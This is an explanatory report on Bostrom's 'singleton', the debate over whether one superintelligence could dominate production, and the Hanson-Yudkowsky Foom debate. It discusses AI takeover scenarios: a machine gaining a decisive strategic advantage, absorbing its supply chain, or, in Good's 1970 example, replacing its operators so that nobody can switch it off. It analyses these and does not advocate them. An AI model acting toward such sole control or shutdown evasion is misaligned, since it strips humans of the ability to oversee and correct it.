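# Bostrom's singleton and the idea that one superintelligence could come to dominate production

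## What Bostrom means by a singleton

A singleton is a hypothetical world order in which one decision-making agency stands above all others and nobody can displace it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the word this meaning in informal remarks in 2002 and set it out in a short note in 2005, at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Writers on artificial intelligence have since used it mostly for the case in which a machine improves its own abilities, outpaces every rival and ends up running the world. In many versions, the machine also stops needing anyone else because it can make, design and discover everything for itself. Bostrom's definition includes much less than this story, and it does not settle whether self-sufficiency would follow from the earlier steps. That question is as much about economics as about intelligence.

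### The definition and the examples

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, uses the term for a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and the note appeared in a philosophy journal in 2006. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, which for Bostrom include taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition doesn't specify who the agency is, how quickly it rose or what it produces.

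Whether a government is a singleton depends largely on who else is within reach. Suppose every state on Earth merges into one government with one army and one tax office, while a settlement on Mars governs itself and can send ships to Earth. Earth's government has no authority over the settlement, which could attack it or shelter its rebels. On Bostrom's definition, Earth's government is a world government but not a singleton. By the same reasoning, many singletons can exist in one universe if they are too far apart to affect each other.

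Bostrom's examples of a singleton are more varied than the later literature suggests. They include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine, meaning one that greatly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field, would also be a singleton if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. Bostrom adds the "transcending upload", a biological mind that someone has copied into a computer and then enhanced until it is superintelligent. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) also lists a stable alliance of leading powers, which might form at the end of a long war if the members could verifiably and permanently bind themselves to it.

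Two further examples involve no ruler. One is a self-enforcing moral code that tells its followers to treat each other better than outsiders. While few people follow it, an outsider loses little. As the following grows, outsiders lose more, and if the followers can detect and punish cheating, joining becomes prudent even for people who do not believe in the code. Eventually everyone joins. Bostrom requires that the code be prescriptive enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole of world society. The other example is convergence, in which all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures come to accept fundamentally the same values, and the values together with their holders make up the "agency". This stretches the word "agency" a long way, as Bostrom more or less admits. Convergence is also less secure than the moral code, because it gives the first of the two powers only if the people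 who share the values would act together against a newcomer who did not.

According to Bostrom, these arrangements share the ability to solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party acts sensibly on its own but all end up worse off. That ability is the main reason to want a singleton. But if a singleton were bad, no outside power would be left to correct it, which is the main reason to fear one.

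A singleton could therefore contain an enormous variety of independent agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its policy. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. It might even deliberately increase the diversity within its domain. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would share the vices of large human bureaucracies, though some singletons would.

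Readers have often missed that Bostrom's term also covers a loose federation with a very effective police force. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025), a paper on AI alignment, describes the singleton as a centralised intelligence that dominates all decision-making, and objects that rigid top-down control creates pressure to overturn it. That objection may well hold against a machine that manages everything, but it does not apply to such a federation.

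### The singleton hypothesis

The singleton hypothesis is the prediction that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom calls it an open question but thinks it is "more likely true than not". In the note, he gives no calculation to support this opinion. Because the hypothesis has no deadline, even many centuries without a singleton would not refute it, but his reasons for it can still be examined.

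The first is the trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and lately to regional alliances and international organisations. If the trend continues, it ends in a singleton. In *From Autonomous Villages to the State* (2005), the anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated that about half a million autonomous political units, most of them villages, existed around 1500 BC, compared with 193 at the time of the lecture. The number halved a little over eleven times in those 3,500 years, or roughly once every 310 years. At the same average pace it would reach one in about another 2,300 years, which fits Carneiro's guess of hundreds of years, maybe thousands.

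The average hides a reversal, however. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2022), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, count 125 sovereign states in 1820, only 54 on the eve of the First World War, and more than 190 today. Bostrom can reply that international organisations are part of the trend, and that they multiplied over the same decades as states did. But these bodies lack the first of the two powers, because their members can leave. In January 2026 the United States ordered its withdrawal from 66 of them, including 31 belonging to the United Nations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026). Patrick and Zaritsky (2026), in *The UN Isn't Declining. It's Decomposing*, report that the UN Security Council, which can make binding decisions and authorise force, passed its fewest resolutions in thirty-five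 years in 2025, and that conflict between states is at an eighty-year high.

A couple of bad years prove little about a process that runs over millennia, and *The Future of Human Evolution* warns against judging it by passing trends in world affairs. The more serious difficulty is what drove the growth of states. Turchin and Gavrilets (2009), in *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies*, agree that the largest states have been growing for five thousand years. But they found that of 65 pre-1800 empires that exceeded a million square kilometres at their peak, more than 90 percent lay in or beside the dry belt from the Sahara to the Gobi, where farmers faced mounted nomads. They argue that war with outsiders held large societies together. A world state would have no outsiders, so they think a stable one is unlikely and expect that it would soon split.

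Carneiro's account of early states partly supports the opposite view. No state formed in the Amazon forest because defeated villages could flee and plant new gardens. In the narrow valleys of coastal Peru, desert, mountains and sea blocked their escape, and the victors absorbed them. A crowded planet resembles the Peruvian valleys. Settlements in space would again give defeated groups somewhere to go, which is perhaps why Bostrom suggests that a singleton could delay colonising space until it knew how to keep its colonists loyal. But Carneiro also observes that groups resent being absorbed and try to break away. The chiefdom of Coosa, in what is now Georgia, had to send a punitive expedition against a subject chiefdom that had stopped paying tribute.

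So the trend alone cannot support the hypothesis. Turchin and Gavrilets allow one exception, a breakthrough that provides a new basis for large-scale cooperation. Bostrom's second ground for the hypothesis is a set of technologies that might provide one: better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, communications and artificial intelligence. With such tools, a singleton might suppress every internal challenge and last for ever, even with no foreign enemy to unite it. But Bostrom also notes that wider use of cryptography could make strongly centralised kinds of singleton harder to form, and he does not say which tendency is stronger.

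Bostrom's third reason for expecting a singleton is that one agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) and use it to stop others from catching up. This argument does not depend on any trend. In 2014 Bostrom called a lead large enough for complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". Disaster could also speed the formation of a singleton, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. Of these arguments, later writers took up the one about a decisive lead, and in doing so confused several claims with one another.

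### Three claims that are easy to run together

*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) confuses what a singleton is with a theory of how one might arise. It defines the singleton scenario as one in which an agent keeps improving itself, seemingly without limit, until it has a decisive strategic advantage. A world federation that governments built by treaty over three centuries would not meet that definition, although it is the first example on Bostrom's list.

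This report uses separate names for three claims. *Explosive growth* is the claim that AI will improve AI in a feedback loop, so capability rises faster and faster. This is usually called an intelligence explosion. *Sole control* is the claim that one agent will end up with Bostrom's two powers. *Self-sufficient production*, or autarky, is the claim that this agent could make everything it needs with few or no goods, workers or ideas from anyone else.

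Explosive growth could happen without sole control if two projects went through the same feedback loop a few weeks apart and neither could disable the other. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) argues that a power with superintelligence may still fail to gain a large enough advantage for sole control. Sole control could also come about without explosive growth, as in Carneiro's account of the gradual formation of a world state.

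The claim that people most often assume without argument is that a singleton is self-sufficient in production. Gancia and colleagues describe the arrangement that would be best if government cost nothing to run. Every locality would be a separate small country with the public services its people prefer, and one union above them would regulate the market for all. If that union also had the means to put down any revolt, it would be a singleton, yet it would produce hardly anything. Its inspectors and police would need food, fuel and computers, which it would buy with taxes from thousands of specialised firms in the member countries that trade with each other. A united Earth is self-sufficient as a territory, because it has nobody outside to trade with, but the agent that rules it would be helpless if its subjects stopped work.

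The reverse case is a colony on a remote island that grows its own food, makes its own tools and buys nothing. It is an autarky, but it controls only its own territory. The Kuikuru of central Brazil came fairly close to this. When Carneiro visited them in 1953, they lived in a politically independent village of about 145 people, and their staple was manioc from their own clearings. Their farming was more productive, per unit of land or of labour, than that of the Inca, who ruled some ten million people, but being able to feed themselves gave the Kuikuru no power over anyone else.

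Sole control does require self-sufficient production in one situation. According to the entry *Singleton* on LessWrong, a discussion forum much concerned with AI risk, a singleton need not support a civilisation and might obliterate it on coming to power. An agent that did so would have removed its suppliers, so it would perish soon afterwards unless it could already run mines, power stations and factories by itself.

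### Why nearly everyone depends on others

That condition is demanding because of the division of labour, in which different people specialise in different tasks. For example, two settlers who each spend half the day baking and half at the forge might each make 10 loaves and 10 nails. If one bakes all day and the other forges all day, and practice and better equipment raise what each makes per hour by half, together they make 30 loaves and 30 nails. Each can then take home 15 of both instead of 10. Neither needs any special talent for this, but each now depends on the other.

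In a modern economy, that dependence runs through supply chains, the sequences of producers behind a finished good. A baker buys flour from a miller, who buys wheat from a farmer, who drives a steel tractor. A mining company dug up the ore for that steel with machines also made of steel, so the chain loops back on itself. A producer who wanted to do without others would have to own every link or redesign the product to need fewer of them.

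Some of this dependence crosses borders, where it is easy to measure. Gancia and colleagues put international trade at about 2 percent of world output in 1820 and over 20 percent by 2010. The number of states rose steeply during the second half of that expansion. This fits the argument in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* (Spolaore, Alesina and Wacziarg, 2000) that when trade is restricted, a country's borders set the size of its market, so large countries have an advantage, whereas under free trade even a small country can sell to the world. The territory a government controls can thus differ greatly in extent from the economy that supplies it.

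### Two kinds of growth

Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. At a constant yearly growth rate *g*, it equals ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*), or roughly 70 divided by the rate in percent. Bostrom (2009) puts the world economy's average growth over the preceding three decades at about 3 percent a year, which gives a doubling time of about 23 years.

Growth with a constant doubling time is exponential. People use the word loosely for anything fast, but a savings account at 1 percent grows exponentially too. Growth is superexponential when the rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. A simple way to get this is to let the growth rate rise in proportion to output, on the thought that a larger economy (or a more capable AI) is better at finding improvements. In symbols, exponential growth follows d*Y*/d*t* = *gY*, and this version of superexponential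 growth follows d*Y*/d*t* = *aY*², where *Y* is output and *a* is a constant. Start both at an output of 1 and a growth rate of 2.5 percent, compounded continuously:

| Year | Output, exponential | Output, superexponential | Growth rate, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.5% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 2 | 5% |
| 30 | 2.1 | 4 | 10% |
| 35 | 2.4 | 8 | 20% |
| 37.5 | 2.6 | 16 | 40% |

For twenty years the two are hard to tell apart. After that the superexponential doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and the formula gives infinite output in year 40. No real economy can produce infinite output, so something must run out and the equation must stop applying before then. The dispute is over how far growth would go first. Physics also limits growth. Bostrom points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that even colonising space in every direction at the speed of light would add resources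 only polynomially, at a rate that rises with the square of time, which any exponential process eventually overtakes.

The difference matters for sole control because a leader's proportional advantage stays constant when both economies grow exponentially at the same rate, but can widen under superexponential growth. Suppose one economy starts at 1 and another at 0.8. With equal exponential growth, the leader stays 1.25 times as large. If each follows the superexponential equation on its own, then by year 35 the leader has reached 8 and the follower only about 2.7, so the leader is three times as large, although neither had a better method. This result depends on the two growing separately. If they instead copy each other's techniques and buy each other's parts, so that the growth rate of each depends on their combined output, both speed up together and the ratio stays at 1.25.

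## 1965 to 2003: the runaway machine and the first economic objection

Whether a leader pulls away thus depends partly on how independently it grows. The first writers on machine intelligence said little about this and wrote instead about speed, and sometimes about who would be in charge. The idea of a producer that needs no suppliers came mostly from nanotechnology, and an economist objected to it in 1999.

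### Speed without self-sufficiency

The usual argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did.

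Good says little about the difference between designing a machine and building it. He comes closest when he discusses a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it doesn't want to lose its job. He replies that it could improve itself instead, "by acquiring new equipment", but he doesn't say from whom. The first machine would need suppliers. Good reckoned that simulating a brain at ten dollars a neuron might cost a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or about 100 million pounds, which was a thousandth of what another writer thought the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world.

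A small calculation shows why the suppliers matter. Suppose the first machine takes twelve months to design its successor, and each successor designs the next in half the time. The result is an explosion, because the design times (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on) add up to less than 24 months however many generations follow. Now suppose an outside chip factory needs three months to make the hardware for each generation. Ten generations then take about 54 months, and after that a new one arrives roughly every three months. Progress may still be quick, but the intervals stop shrinking unless the machine speeds up the factory too.

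In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected intelligent machines to communicate so closely that it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one or several. He wanted there to be only one eventually, an oracle controlled by the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia each built one, the two machines would decide to connect themselves, and that this might lead to world government. He was at least half joking, but the result would resemble a singleton formed by merger rather than by one side winning a race. In a note he also wondered whether a very large brain might become unmanageable, as some businesses and countries do, though he thought the facts that suggested this had better explanations.

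Other early texts come closer to the idea of one machine dominating production. Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early ideas about dangerous machines, quotes Good's 1959 remark that people would no longer need to work after an explosion. This remark is about machines in general replacing human labour, and one machine might still depend on all the others. In 1970 Good described a machine that recommends its own operators and later replaces them with robots, so that nobody can switch it off. Such a machine would no longer need its operators, but it would still need a power station and everything that keeps the station running.

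The same timeline quotes a 1966 passage by a writer named Cade, who argued that any major nation with a superior machine intelligence at its head would soon dominate the world. Other nations would then have to hand their own governments to machines or submit, and the process would end in "a single supreme central authority" over the whole Earth. Cade's prediction rests on competition between states and doesn't require a feedback loop. The machine doesn't have to produce anything either, because it governs a country that already has farms and factories.

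The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized "singularity" as the name for the runaway. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces the warning that goes with it to an essay Vinge published in 1983, although Good had described the feedback loop about two decades earlier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge reports that John von Neumann had used the word in conversation in the 1950s, apparently about technical progress in general. Vinge reserved it for the arrival of intelligence greater than human, which he said he would be surprised to see before 2005 or after 2030.

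Vinge argued that natural selection tests each change on living animals, whereas people can try out a plan in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials faster still would bring about in a century what people had expected to take a million years, if it happened at all. They could also create minds more intelligent than themselves in even less time. He thought the event that set this off might surprise even the researchers who caused it, and he wondered what the world would look like a month or two later, or a day or two.

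But Vinge was not thinking particularly of a lone machine. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and only one is a computer that becomes superhuman by itself. The others are large computer networks together with their users, people linked very closely to computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. His essay makes no claim of self-sufficient production, and some of his asides suggest the opposite. He thought new ideas had once taken decades to spread through the culture and now took about eighteen months. He also believed that the computer systems of 1993 would break down under their own complexity if their administrators could not ask one another for help on USENET, an early network of discussion groups. Even his argument that nobody could stop the singularity relies on there being rivals. If one country banned an advance in automation, he argued, someone else would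 get it first, which is true only if a rival is close behind.

### Factories that copy themselves

The engineer Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), a popular book about nanotechnology, brought self-sufficiency into the discussion. The book centers on the assembler, a machine too small to see that builds things, including more assemblers, by putting molecules in place. If every assembler copied itself once a day, one would become more than a billion after thirty days, as long as the raw materials lasted. Drexler warned that the first state to develop assemblers could quickly build a decisive armed force. Vinge recalls that Drexler also suggested governments with this technology might decide they no longer needed citizens.

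Both sole control and self-sufficient production appear here, and neither requires a machine that keeps improving its own mind. There are many replicators, and an ordinary human government could rule through them. Drexler also discussed superhuman machines, but according to Vinge, he thought people could use them safely by confining them or giving them rules.

Drexler later moved from free-roaming replicators to factories about the size of a refrigerator. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, describe a design of his from 1991 and 1992 in which no single device can copy itself. Each device is specialised, but together they make every component that any of them needs, so the factory as a whole can expand or build a duplicate. This division of labour makes the factory self-sufficient, though someone must still provide a suitable environment. Freitas and Merkle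 also quote Drexler's earlier caution in *Engines of Creation* that assemblers could not build everything that could exist.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, combines Good's machine with Drexler's factory. He argues that a superintelligence would quickly develop any technology that people could then foresee, including mature molecular manufacturing. That would lead to very powerful computers, self-reproducing space probes and weapons probably able to disarm a nuclear power safely. With these inventions and its intellectual superiority, the superintelligence "may become unstoppably powerful". The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take days rather than years. Bostrom calls the possibility of such a sudden arrival the "singularity hypothesis", which is distinct from his singleton hypothesis.

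He leaves the number of machines open. Once one artificial mind exists, another copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it, so there could soon be a great many, although concentrating the computing power in a single super-intellect might be more efficient. He also doesn't claim outright that such a machine would be self-sufficient. Molecular manufacturing might make it so, but the machine would first have to invent the technology and get the earliest equipment built, presumably in existing factories.

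Whether a machine could dominate the world also depends on its opponents. Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparison with the best individual brains, and he excludes corporations and the scientific community because they are not integrated enough to count as single intellects. But a machine that tried to overpower the world would face corporations, governments and scientists working together. Bostrom says only that a superintelligence would "possibly" be better at research than all humans combined, so a machine could meet his definition without being that capable.

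### Hanson's charge

In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999, revised 2001), the economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, proposed that writers about the future tended to overlook how much people depend on one another, and so expected too much independence in future technologies and societies. He was addressing people who, like him, expected enormous changes within a century. Many clever and well-informed people did not expect such changes, and Hanson thought his own side should look for its own biases before diagnosing theirs.

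Hanson begins by noting that cells make most of what they need, and that animal bodies require little more than food, water, air and some warmth. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small tribes that supported themselves. The worldwide division of labour is very recent, and its gains far exceed the cost of moving goods. Specialists who work near each other are also much better at improving their specialty. Hanson suspects that people so readily restrict trade between nations because they have not fully taken this in, and that futurists unconsciously picture future society as "the largely self-sufficient small tribe of our evolutionary heritage".

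Hanson's first example is space colonies. Many enthusiasts compared them with European settlement of the Americas, but the early settlers came from farming communities that were already mostly self-sufficient, and could use familiar methods in a similar environment. Large-scale settlement began only when moving across the ocean cost about as much as moving within Europe. A colony in space could exchange plenty of information with Earth, but it could import only a tiny fraction of its materials. Hanson observes that hardly anyone wants to build self-sufficient colonies under the sea or in Antarctica, even though these would be easier.

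Hanson next addresses the general-purpose nanofactory, which he calls a "genie". It would turn a few standard chemicals into any ordinary consumer product, and into more factories. When he wrote, manufacturing accounted for about 15% of GDP (the value of everything an economy produces), and physical capital for manufacturing, such as plant and machinery, for about 5%. Atomic control would directly lower the cost of only the physical capital. If that capital became free and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 5%, or a little more than a year's growth at the pace Hanson gives for the last century. If all manufacturing became free, the gain would equal about three and a half years' growth.

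That calculation leaves out what people might do with nearly free machines, above all build many more of them, so we can learn little from it about the long run. Hanson's other point about nanofactories is stronger. A genie would have to take any design, work out a plant that could produce it, and then handle quality control, waste and errors without help. This requires artificial intelligence far beyond anything available at the time, so nanotechnology alone would not give anyone a self-sufficient factory. In Bostrom's story the intelligence comes before the factory, which answers this difficulty but leaves the machine dependent on ordinary suppliers until the factory exists.

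Hanson also counted human-like AI as a dream of autarky. Ordinary software is cheap to copy but expensive to adapt, because it relies heavily on its surroundings, while human workers are expensive but adaptable, because they have common sense. An AI with human breadth would depend much less on context than any program that existed then. Hanson expected software as a whole to become much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass for human in conversation. He was wrong about this, since the large language models of the 2020s are single modules with very broad knowledge that can pass for human in conversation. They still depend on the division of labour in production, though, because they run on chips and electricity from many other firms.

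Two more of Hanson's examples are not about manufacturing. "Crypto credentials" would let people keep a separate digital identity for each relationship, and under "private law" the rules between any two people would depend only on a treaty between their chosen legal services. Hanson objects that small leaks would connect the identities, and that people want a say in the laws that govern the strangers they meet. These objections may be good, but they have little to do with the gains from specialisation, so the examples on his list seem loosely related rather than instances of a single mistake.

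### What a local singularity would need

The remaining dream on the list, which Hanson calls a "local singularity", is the one that bears on the singleton. A small country or a large corporation makes sudden advances in some field, and those advances improve its ability to make more. If this happens often enough, and fast and quietly enough at first, the group can take over more or less everything before anyone stops it. The advance could be a computer program that learns to improve itself or a breakthrough in nanotechnology.

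Hanson accepts the idea of fast growth. By his figures, the world economy doubled about every 200,000 years before farming, about every 1,000 years between the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and about every 15 years over the last century or so. (Bostrom's growth rate for recent decades implies a doubling time of 23 years.) Growth became some 200 times faster at the first transition and nearly 70 times faster at the second. A third jump within that range would shorten the doubling time to between four and twelve weeks. Hanson thought still faster growth was not crazy to imagine. He wrote in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that he expected a change more dramatic than either of the earlier two.

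He doubts it would be local, because the world economy has so far grown together. For example, designing smaller computer chips keeps getting harder, but a richer world can afford to spend more on the problem. A group that cut itself off would lose the benefit of everyone else's growing wealth. In the past, when regions were isolated from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

According to Hanson, a local singularity therefore needs two assumptions. First, progress in the field must depend only on advances in that same field, which a small group of researchers can keep producing at will. Second, great progress in that field alone must be enough for the group to take over the world. He wrote that no technology had yet met this description. A chess program that learns by playing against itself comes fairly close to independent progress, but winning at chess does not let anyone take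 over the world. Nuclear weapons gave the United States enormous military power in 1945, but building them took a vast industrial effort, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

People who expect a runaway machine have a good answer to the demand that progress in one field be enough for a takeover. Good's machine by definition excels at every intellectual activity, so progress in machine intelligence would also be progress in weapons design, finance and persuasion. Independence from suppliers is harder to achieve, but Hanson asks for more of it than a takeover requires. A project that buys its chips depends on the chip industry, yet it could outgrow its rivals if the chipmakers kept selling to it and could expand fast enough. Its lead would be at risk if they refused, fell behind its needs, or sold equally good chips to everyone else. In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky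 answered that a sufficiently capable machine could absorb the supply chain.

### The argument and the diagnosis of bias

*Dreams of Autarky* argues that small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade with the rest of the world, and the groups that trade remain far more capable. Suppose an isolated workshop can make 1 unit a day, and a workshop of the same size with access to world markets can make 20. If new tools multiply both figures by ten, the isolated workshop makes 10 and the connected one makes 200. The isolated workshop makes more than before, but still only one-twentieth as much as the connected one.

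This is a strong reason to expect that groups with a choice will stay connected, and it defeats the common inference that a group able to do much more alone will soon go it alone. It does not show that an isolated group can never win. If the isolated workshop improved a thousandfold and kept its method secret while the other improved only tenfold, it would make 1,000 units against 200. The dispute over a local singularity is about whether anyone could do that, and the history of trade can't settle it. The comparison is also between small groups. A machine with an economy's worth of factories could divide labour within itself, like Drexler's specialist devices on a far larger scale. Hanson's argument applies most strongly before that point, while the machine is small compared with the rest of the economy.

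In *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (2000) admitted that the argument is weaker for ideas than for goods. A reader, Chris Hibbert, had pointed out that people also depend on one another for inventions and discoveries, which makes it less likely that one group would reach a breakthrough far ahead of everyone else. Hanson replied that he had given this less emphasis because the case "isn't quite as strong here", though it was still reasonably strong. He didn't explain the difference, but one likely reason is that a factory needs regular deliveries, whereas someone who has learned a technique can keep using it without further contact. This matters for the runaway machine because its advantage is supposed to lie mainly in ideas. It could start with everything humanity has published and keep using that knowledge without new supplies from anyone.

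Hanson's diagnosis of bias is a much weaker argument. If futurists do picture the future as a tribe, readers should put less trust in scenarios that just feel natural, and should ask where the parts, power and repairs would come from. But a biased person can still be right, so the diagnosis cannot show that any particular scenario is false. Hanson concedes early in the essay that each side can explain the other's beliefs by some common human bias. He relies on a resemblance among six examples he picked himself, and did not survey what futurists in general expected. Vinge's network of computers and users, which might wake up as a whole, doesn't look much like a self-sufficient tribe.

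Hanson grants that high levels of autarky are "not physically impossible", and the cells in his own essay illustrate this. He asks whether people will choose autarky given its economic cost, and expects that colonies and companies that could trade instead mostly won't. But a machine that had wiped out its suppliers would no longer have that choice, and a ruler afraid of an embargo might accept a much poorer economy to avoid depending on anyone.

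## 2008: the debate over whether one project could grow alone

Hanson's 1999 essay asked how a small group could outgrow a world on which it depended for almost everything. Yudkowsky gave his answer in late 2008, when the two argued for about a month on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, reprint the posts with some of the comments and a few later restatements. ("Foom" is slang for an AI that improves itself at tremendous speed.)

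Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century. They agreed that programmers might write it, or that engineers might build an emulation, a computer copy of a human brain accurate enough to think. They disagreed about how likely it was that one hand-written program would go suddenly, and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

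### A firm that improves its own tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. He said that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. Sometimes tools aid each other in a circle, and if the circle is short and the aid is strong, they improve together quickly. Most of these bursts soon die down. Hanson counted no more than three in human history that greatly and lastingly changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool claims to have found the next one. It may sell a few minor patents, but it plans to keep its main improvements for its own toolmakers until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

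Hanson also gave a real example, the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would improve rapidly together. Engelbart's team invented the mouse and built a working hypertext system (documents that link to one another). In 1968 they demonstrated both, along with video conferencing and email, to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Engelbart never suggested that he might take over the world, but Hanson could think of nobody who had come closer to UberTool's plan. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Their tools do not seem to have made them radically productive, even at improving the tools.

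Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. Besides a few key insights, most tools need thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of machine minds, or a single one, should do any better.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Most of the work of writing happens in parts of the brain that nobody can inspect or edit, and a word processor helps only with the typing. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much effort went into using the typewriter, an expected improvement of 20 percent would shrink to 2 percent. That gain would also do little to produce another. Yudkowsky compared it to running a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, on its own code. The compiler may become 50 percent faster, but repeating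 the process brings no further gain.

His other point matters more for the singleton. Engelbart's group made only a small fraction of the progress it used. If a group makes 1 percent of the progress it relies on and becomes 50 percent better at making it, its overall gain is half a percent. The other 99 percent comes from outside, where its rivals can get it too. A company in this position can keep trade secrets, but it will not pull far ahead. Yudkowsky concluded that a project could grow explosively only if it carried out most of the processes that drive its growth itself. So he accepted Hanson's premise that a group that depends on the world's research cannot pull far ahead of the world, but he thought some future group might stop depending on it.

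Kaj Sotala, who summarized the debate for the same volume, compares this to Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a computer program runs when only part of it is sped up. If a fraction *f* of the work speeds up *n* times, the whole speeds up by a factor of 1/[(1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*]. If *f* is 1 percent, even an infinite speed-up of that part makes the whole only about 1 percent faster. The maximum overall speed-up is tenfold if *f* is 90 percent and a hundredfold if it is 99 percent.

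Amdahl's law sets a stricter limit than Yudkowsky's own arithmetic because it describes steps that must happen in sequence, as when a chip designer waits for the factory. If inside and outside contributions simply add up, there is no such limit. A group that contributed 1 percent of progress and then increased its contribution a thousandfold would have about eleven times as much total progress as before, even if the outsiders contributed no more than before. A runaway project would therefore have to absorb the suppliers it waits for, but not those whose work only adds to its own.

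### Absorbing the supply chain

Yudkowsky described how this might happen in his post *Total Nano Domination*. He began by noting that people had used computers to design better computers for decades, yet no company or country had compounded an advantage in computing until it ruled the world.

A firm that writes better software still buys its chips from Intel and its electricity from a utility. It could build a chip factory and a power station as good as theirs, but that would be expensive. As long as it buys these things and keeps its own methods secret, it cannot use those methods to improve the chips or make the power cheaper. Its improvements compound only through the work it does itself. The more of its suppliers' work it takes over, the more chances there are for one improvement to lead to another.

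Molecular nanotechnology would remove the need for most purchases. A factory that builds things atom by atom could use the atoms around it as an unlimited stock of perfectly machined parts. If it can make solar cells, it also has energy, and it can make more factories. Yudkowsky guesses that sending a modern computer back to 1950 would not let anyone conquer the world, not even the Soviet Union, because the power of computing depends on a supply chain of chip factories. But someone with a nanofactory and a library of designs, including fusion generators and surveillance bacteria, might be able to, because they could produce what they needed without outside suppliers.

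He then raised a serious difficulty himself, which is that self-replication comes in degrees. A machine might make 25, 50, 90 or 99 percent of itself and still need one expensive computer chip from elsewhere. If twenty-five countries are racing, sharing some results and hiding others, no single country will suddenly have self-replication while the rest have none. By the time the leader's machines can build copies of themselves from whatever lies around, many other countries will have machines that can do so from prepared materials. Everyone will also still have nuclear missiles, which deter an attacker with crude nanotechnology.

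Yudkowsky was willing to believe in this smooth path mainly because design stays hard after manufacturing becomes easy. Programmers control every bit in a computer, but getting the computer to do what they want still takes enormous work. Even a group with the first complete replicator would have to design weapons or some other means of governing, and a week's lead might not be enough for that.

Progress toward full self-replication is less smooth than the percentages suggest, though. If the parts a machine makes for itself cost nothing, the budget for one whole machine covers the purchased parts of two machines at 50 percent self-replication, ten at 90 percent and a hundred at 99 percent. A leader at 99 percent therefore has a tenfold cost advantage over a rival at 90 percent. But both still need the chip, so until they can make the last 1 percent of parts themselves, the chipmaker's output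 limits them both, and the chipmaker can refuse to sell to either.

### A lead of fifty minutes

Yudkowsky next added researchers who live inside the computers. In this version, nanotechnology is already mature, and many states are racing to emulate a brain well enough for the copy to do research. One succeeds a day before the others. Its emulations run at 10,000 times human speed, so one hour outside gives them a little over a year to think. They use it to repair their own faults and reach 100,000 times human speed. In the next hour they get more than ten years, reach a million times human speed and start work on intelligence itself.

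A second version needs a much smaller lead. In it, everyone already has emulations running at 10,000 times human speed, and one state finds a way to make its own think 50 percent faster, fifty minutes before anyone else does. Fifty minutes gives emulations 500,000 minutes of thought at the original speed, or about 347 days, and nearly a year and a half at the improved speed. The leader's researchers use the extra half year to find two more improvements of the same size. By the time the rivals catch up with the first improvement, the leader's emulations think 2.25 times as fast as theirs (1.5 × 1.5). The same lead in minutes therefore produces a larger lead in ability as everyone speeds up.

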